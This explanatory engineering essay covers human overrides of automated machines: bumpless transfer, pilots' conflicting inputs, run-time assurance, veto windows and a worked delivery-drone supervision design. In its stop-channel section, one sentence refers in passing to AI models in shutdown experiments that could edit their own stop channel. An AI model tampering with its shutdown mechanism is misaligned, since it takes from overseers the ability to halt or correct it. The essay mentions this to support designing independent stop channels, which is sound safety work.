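A handover jolts a machine if the old and new controllers are sending different commands at the switch. Bumpless transfer avoids this by making the idle controller track the active one. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020), a control engineering textbook, describes a way to do this: continually adjust the correction the idle controller has built up from past errors until the controller's output is close to the manual command.

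Suppose full throttle is 1 unit, and a cruise control adds 0.1 units of throttle per second for every metre per second that the car is below its set speed. The driver takes over with a throttle of 0.3 and spends a minute driving 2 metres per second below the set speed. Without tracking, the controller winds up even though it isn't in use, adding 0.2 units every second and ending the minute with 12 extra units. When the driver hands back control, the throttle opens fully and stays open until the controller has subtracted the excess.

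With tracking, the controller also moves its output toward the driver's throttle, at two units per second for every unit of difference between them. The output settles where this correction balances the build-up from the speed error, 0.1 above the driver's throttle, so the handover causes a step of only 0.1. In general the step is *ke*/*t*, where *e* is the speed error, *k* is the rate at which the controller builds up effort and *t* is the strength of the tracking. Doubling *t* halves the step, but Åström and Murray warn that if tracking is too strong, sensor noise can wrongly reset the controller.

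There is no step if the car is already at its set speed. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) likewise gives rules for bumpless transfer that assume the system is steady and on target when control switches, though it says engineers can extend them. But people often override a machine because it is unsteady and off target.

Another way to avoid a jolt is to change the target to the current value when the system returns to automatic. Brian Hrankowsky, an engineer writing on the automation blog ISA Interchange, says "bumpless transfer" nearly always means this in the plants where he works. In the car, the set speed would fall by 2 metres a second. The handover would be smooth, but a driver who expected the old speed would experience an automation surprise.

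Engineers can also spread a handover over several seconds. *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of CACC* (2024) tested this for cars that follow one another under automatic speed control. The gradual handover reduced swings in speed compared with an immediate takeover, but took longer. It suits planned takeovers better than emergencies, because if the driver's share of control rises evenly over ten seconds, a driver trying to avoid a collision has only a fifth of the control after two seconds. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) adjusts the handover to how well the driver is doing. This improved path-following and stability in simulation, but it has not yet been tested with human drivers.

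### Two pilots and one aircraft

When two people can send commands at once, the designer needs a rule for turning them into one command. On an Airbus A320, the pilots' sidesticks are not mechanically linked, and the computers add the two inputs, up to the maximum for one stick. If one pilot pulls back 80% of the way and the other pushes forward 30%, the aircraft responds as if one pilot had pulled back 50%.

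Either pilot can take sole control by holding down a priority button, which switches off the other stick and turns on a red light in front of the pilot who has lost control. If both press, the last to press gets control. Holding the button for more than 40 seconds keeps the other stick off after the button is released, although either pilot can reactivate it.

The priority button settles a conflict immediately, but only if a pilot uses it properly. In December 2014 an Indonesia AirAsia A320 stalled and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 162 people aboard. As the aircraft climbed towards the stall, the first officer pulled almost fully back while the captain pushed slightly forward, so the combined command was still nose-up. The captain later pressed the button twice, for two seconds and then five. The spoken "dual input" warning never sounded because the stall warning took precedence.

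Mechanically linked controls don't solve the problem. *Dual inputs*, an article by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes a 2022 flight in which both pilots of an Air France Boeing 777 approaching Paris moved the controls at the same time for 53 seconds. Linked controls have a mechanism that separates them under strong opposing forces, in case one side jams. On this flight, the pilots' opposing inputs triggered it, and their pitch controls were separated for 12 seconds.

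BEA also reports that the airline found dual inputs on 0.4 of every 1,000 Boeing 777 flights in 2022, close to the 0.44 for its Airbus fleet. Airbus crews were more likely to report them because the Airbus alerts them to dual inputs and the Boeing doesn't. Airlines could learn more about conflicts if every aircraft had such a warning.

Taking priority can disrupt other work. During a go-around in Sydney in June 2025, a Jetstar captain accidentally moved their sidestick, then pressed the priority button and took over. The handover interrupted the crew's sequence of actions, and they retracted the first stage of flap after the landing gear instead of before it, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Dual input alert during A321 go-around following long flare and lateral deviation* (2026). This did no harm, but it might have if the crew had had less margin.

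### A simple controller in reserve

Run-time assurance pairs a sophisticated controller, which may be too complicated to verify, with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the system gets close to a safety limit. The sophisticated controller can be a computer or a person, so run-time assurance can also limit the harm from a bad override.

The simple controller needs a plan that still works when it takes over. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested one way to ensure this on a modified F-16 fighter. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position and speed. In most tests, this was a level 180-degree turn. The aircraft is in a safe condition if it can complete the simulated turn without exceeding any limit.

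The room an aircraft needs to turn is easy to underestimate. An aircraft flying at speed *v* and bank angle *φ* turns with a radius of *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres a second and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. A jet heading straight for the edge of its permitted airspace must start turning at least that far away, and earlier if it has to roll first.

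Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the backup command and gives the backup more weight as the margin shrinks. Suppose the pilot wants to roll at 20 degrees a second towards the boundary and the backup wants to roll at 10 degrees a second away from it. If the mixture is a weighted average and the backup has three-quarters of the weight, the aircraft rolls away at 2.5 degrees a second. Mixing the commands avoids a sudden switch, and the pilot regains full control by steering away from the boundary.

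The system passed all 14 of its test points over five flights in September 2024, including some in which pilots tried to break the limits. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and inside its permitted airspace. The aircraft sometimes briefly exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g, because it took a moment to respond to the system's commands. In related tests, a small drone flying at more than 100 kilometres an hour stopped before reaching a virtual fence.

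Unlike switching control between a human and a computer, mixing their commands can produce an action that matches neither command. If a driver steers left around a tree and the computer steers right, the average may send the car straight into it. A pilot whose control is gradually reduced may also not know how much remains. George and colleagues found that drivers in their study disliked resistance in the steering, and they recommend that designers make clear who has authority and what the automation is going to do.

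A backup plan can also prevent one accident while making another more likely. For example, a drone might dodge a bird but use so much battery that it crashes before reaching a landing site. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier systems mainly check for dangers such as collisions and leaving the road. Its framework also checks whether the vehicle will have enough resources left to finish its task.

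The same planning helps when a remote operator loses contact with a robot. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) lists stopping and moving out of danger among the protective responses for a robot that its operator can no longer command. The designer has to choose how long the robot waits before responding. A short wait causes needless stops whenever the signal drops briefly, but a long one leaves the robot unsupervised.

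### Choosing the length of a veto window

Designers should measure how long operators take to veto an action under their normal workload and with their usual screens, then make the veto window long enough for the slower responses. If half of operators respond within 3 seconds and 95% within 8, and the equipment adds another second, a four-second window would catch only half of attempted vetoes, while a nine-second window would catch 95%.

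Measuring the slowest responses takes many trials. A designer needs about 300 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing even one response from the slowest 1%.

Researchers can collect more data by testing each person repeatedly. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) reports a simulator study in which each driver took over control nine times at 100 kilometres an hour, each time interrupting a memory task. Recent practice speeds people up, so the designer should add a margin to times measured this way.

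Longer veto windows also delay every correct action. A system that acts 1,000 times a day, with a nine-second window each time, would spend two and a half hours a day waiting. If the action can't wait that long, the designer should slow the machine down, ask for approval earlier or accept that the veto will often fail. Shortening the window just to fit the schedule keeps the appearance of a safeguard but leaves people too little time to use the veto.

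### Showing what the override did

A light on a stop button may show only that somebody pressed it. The command may not have reached the machine, or the machine may have received it and failed to stop. SKYbrary's *SE032* (2022), a safety recommendation for new airliners, says the aircraft should alert the crew if its response differs significantly from what the autopilot was commanded to do. Designers could apply the same principle to overrides by alerting the operator when the machine's response differs significantly from the command.

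*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends showing current data next to past and expected values, and making signals easy to tell apart. A supervisor stopping a robot could see its speed plotted against the expected braking curve, and would notice a weak brake well before the robot should have stopped. Jalaeian and colleagues based their advice on 120 articles and revised it after feedback from practitioners, but did not test whether it prevents operators' mistakes. More feedback also gives operators more signals to attend to, and on the AirAsia flight one warning silenced another.

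### More choices than a stop button

Some lorry drivers switch off their automatic emergency braking near motorway entrances, because cars joining closely in front can trigger unwanted braking. The drivers sometimes forget to switch it back on. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, suggests a button that suspends the system for a set time. The system then switches itself back on and signals that it is on again.

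This is an example of intervenability, the principle that people should be able to temporarily change an automated system's behaviour without shutting it down. Herrmann, who developed the idea from earlier work with Schmidt, describes six levels of intervention that take increasing mental effort.

| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system | Stop automatic parking until some children have passed |
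| 2 | Takes detailed control for a while | Drive through roadworks by hand |
| 3 | Temporarily changes a setting | Slow down through attractive scenery |
| 4 | Changes a setting to see what happens | Raise an alarm threshold in a heating system |
| 5 | Changes a setting for a future period | Water the garden less for several days |
| 6 | Changes several connected processes | Delay household appliances until the sun is out |

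The interface should show who is in control and when an intervention starts and ends. The user should be able to end it quickly and, where necessary, undo its effects or compensate for them.

Herrmann argues that people avoid emergency stops because restarting is slow and expensive, so they let a bad process continue. A pause that let them resume quickly and at little expense could encourage them to act sooner. But choosing among six kinds of intervention takes time, so a fast machine still needs one obvious stop control. Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has built a complete interface of this kind, which makes the idea hard to test.

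In recent work on human-robot teams, Mavridou and colleagues collected 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers. Eleven of these requirements cover overriding or shutting down a robot, which people must be able to do without accidentally harming the crew or vehicle. Designers should also specify who stabilises the system during a failure, who diagnoses the problem and who decides what happens next.

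One of these requirements is that after a detected failure, a robot should resume only when somebody deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace. Herrmann's automatic return to normal operation suits other situations, such as a pause for passing children, which can safely expire if the sensors work. If the robot stopped because of a faulty sensor, it should stay stopped until somebody restarts it.

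### A stop channel that doesn't fail with the machine

A stop command that passes through the software it is meant to stop may fail when that software fails. Suppose the main software fails on one flight in 1,000 and the stop channel fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in 100,000. If a tenth of the main software's faults also disable the stop channel, both fail on about one flight in 9,200, almost 11 times as often.

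A second copy of the same software gives little protection against shared failures. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents in engineering, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about such failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. The usual defence is to use different designs. A stop channel, for example, could have a separate radio, power supply and simple processor, perhaps programmed by another team.

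A separate channel can also stop the machine when nothing is wrong, and an attacker may find it easier to use than the main system. The channel is also not independent if the machine can edit it, as the AI models could in the shutdown experiments.

### Practising the override

Drills give people practice and show whether they can still respond in time. Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, found that drivers with previous experience of handing control back and forth had a lower risk of an unsafe takeover. They judged safety by reaction time, so this is weaker evidence that practice improves judgement than that it speeds up reactions.

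Practice does not make a dangerous design safe. In 2014, the captain of a Virgin Australia ATR 72 descending towards Sydney took hold of the controls without telling the first officer. Their opposing inputs triggered the mechanism for separating jammed controls. The manoeuvre exceeded the aircraft's load limit, badly damaged its tail and injured a cabin crew member.

The ATSB found that the design standard required controls to be strong enough to withstand opposing inputs, but did not require an assessment of how those inputs would affect control of the aircraft. The European regulator replied that pilot training should be used to limit such inputs first, before it considered changing the standard. Training may make opposing inputs rarer, but it doesn't change the ATR's mechanism for crews who still make them.

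A drill should include everyone the real response depends on. A robotaxi company that practises only with its own staff, for example, won't discover that a fire dispatcher can't reach it by phone.

### A delivery drone with a remote supervisor

Suppose a company runs 60 drones with six remote supervisors. Each drone cruises at 15 metres a second, then hovers at 30 metres and lowers its parcel on a cable.

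**Time budget.** Video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the supervisor, and commands take 0.3 seconds to reach the drone. The drone needs another 0.4 seconds to check a command and begin acting on it. In drills, 95% of supervisors notice a problem and decide within 8 seconds. The total is 9 seconds, in which a cruising drone travels 135 metres. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, it needs another 37.5 metres to stop. The drone must therefore avoid anything closer than about 170 metres by itself, and the supervisor handles slower problems, such as an approaching storm.

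**Safe states and commitment points.** A hovering drone uses up its battery, so its only safe state is on the ground, with the rotors stopped, at a place the company has checked. The company reserves emergency landing sites for each drone in advance, so that two drones never head for the same one. In flight, the drone keeps recalculating which places it can reach. With 320 seconds of battery left, for example, it might need 287 seconds to fly home and land, or 60 seconds to reach its nearest reserved site. It could then hover for 33 seconds and still get home, or for 260 seconds and still reach the site. The supervisor's screen shows a countdown for each.

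| Phase | Commitment point | Stop command before it | Stop command after it | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 10 metres up | Land again | Climb, then hover | Launch pad |
| Cruise | Just enough battery to reach the reserved site | Hover | Fly to the site | Reserved site |
| Lowering the parcel | Parcel touches the ground | Stop the winch, then raise the parcel | Keep the cable slack | Home or reserved site |
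| Landing | 3 metres up | Climb, then hover | Finish landing | Landing pad |

**Arbitration.** The drone's collision avoidance overrides the supervisor in the last few seconds before an impact, when a remote command would arrive too late. Otherwise, the supervisor overrides the route-planning software. A second supervisor can take over by pressing a priority button, and the drone never mixes the two supervisors' commands. If a supervisor steers by hand, the planner tracks those commands so that the return to automatic flight is smooth. Every command includes the phase shown on the supervisor's screen. If the drone has since entered another phase, it uses the table's response for the new phase.

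**Backup and loss of link.** A simple, separate controller takes over if the main computer is about to steer the drone off the permitted route or out of reach of every landing site. If a cruising drone loses contact for ten seconds, it flies to its reserved site. If it loses contact while lowering a parcel, it raises the parcel again. The supervisor can use an independent radio channel to cut the motors and open a parachute. This is a last resort because a drone falling from 60 metres at 5 metres a second, in a wind of the same speed, would drift 60 metres and might land on a road.

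**Feedback and veto window.** After each command, the screen shows whether the drone received it, which response it chose, what its sensors measure and what it will do next. Before lowering a parcel, the drone hovers for ten seconds while a supervisor checks the garden. This is long enough for 95% of vetoes, which take 9 seconds or less. If the drone's own camera has a poor view, it waits for the supervisor's approval instead of lowering the parcel when no veto arrives.

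**Staffing.** If each drone makes a delivery every 20 minutes, the fleet makes three a minute. Each delivery takes 30 seconds to check and lower, which occupies 1.5 supervisors on average. If each drone also sends a help request every half-hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, that occupies one more. The total is 2.5, so six supervisors can manage this comfortably.

In a storm, each drone might send a request every three minutes, and answering them all would take ten supervisors. The company can suspend deliveries, but six people can answer only 12 requests a minute, enough for 36 drones. At least 24 must therefore land without sending a request, and preferably more, since queues grow quickly when people are working near full capacity. When the wait for a supervisor passes 20 seconds, the software stops new launches and sends the drones with the least battery to their reserved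 sites.

### A countermand that arrives too late

Suppose a child runs under a parcel that is 6 metres above the ground and descending at 1.5 metres a second, so that it will land in 4 seconds. The supervisor takes 4 seconds to notice and decide to stop it, half the 8 allowed for. The equipment adds another second, so the command takes effect one second after the parcel has landed.

The drone has passed the commitment point, so it keeps the cable slack and notifies the supervisor that the parcel is on the ground. Carrying out the override command would have pulled the parcel up just as the child reached for it. The supervisor can wait for the child to leave before detaching the parcel. The design has prevented this second danger, but the parcel may already have hit the child.

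Lowering the parcel at 0.5 metres a second over the last 6 metres would let the same supervisor stop it 3.5 metres above the ground. A supervisor who took 8 seconds would stop it at 1.5 metres, still low enough to hit a taller child. Each delivery would take 8 seconds longer, so deliveries would occupy an average of 1.9 supervisors instead of 1.5. If the child appeared when the parcel was 2 metres up, even the faster supervisor would be too late.

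In that case, only the drone's own sensors could stop the parcel in time. If the drone and the supervisor rely on the same camera, rain on the lens could block both their views, so the drone needs a second kind of sensor. The phase check can also fail. If the parcel catches on a hedge and the cable goes slack, the drone may register a landing and reject a command to raise the parcel.

### Can the safeguards cause accidents?

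That last failure could not happen on a simpler drone. Critics of added override logic can make the same objection to every technique here, since each new sensor or rule can malfunction or act at the wrong time. This happened in the ATR accident, when a mechanism meant for jammed controls responded to two pilots pulling in opposite directions.

Even a very reliable monitor can produce many false alarms. Suppose the drone's backup monitor checks for danger ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks. A 20-minute flight has 12,000 checks, so about 1.2% of flights will have a false alarm. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove most random errors, but the drone would travel another 3 metres before responding. This requirement would also do little about errors caused by rain on a lens, because the rain affects every check.

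One response is to keep the monitor simple enough to verify. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors that flew on NASA drones and warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team proved the monitors' code correct and used tests to support the claims that it would not crash or use too much time or memory. This is good evidence that the code meets its specification, but it can't show that the specification is right. The ATR's mechanism might have passed a similar check.

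Flight tests can find some of these mistakes. Guardrails' 14 successes are encouraging, but a system that failed 19% of such tests would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 14. The tests also concentrated on whether Guardrails would hold its limits under pressure. Learning how often it interferes needlessly would take many hours of ordinary flying. False interventions are a recognised problem in airliners, and SKYbrary recommends that an autopilot's internal monitor should not disconnect the autopilot while it is properly correcting a deviation.

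How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the machine does in response. In a million flights, the drone's monitor would raise about 12,000 false alarms. Preventing nine accidents over the same flights would justify those alarms only if fewer than about one in 1,300 caused an equally serious accident. Needless landings at a reserved site would probably meet that standard, but needless parachute descents over a city might not, so the company should require much stronger evidence before letting software open the parachute on its own.
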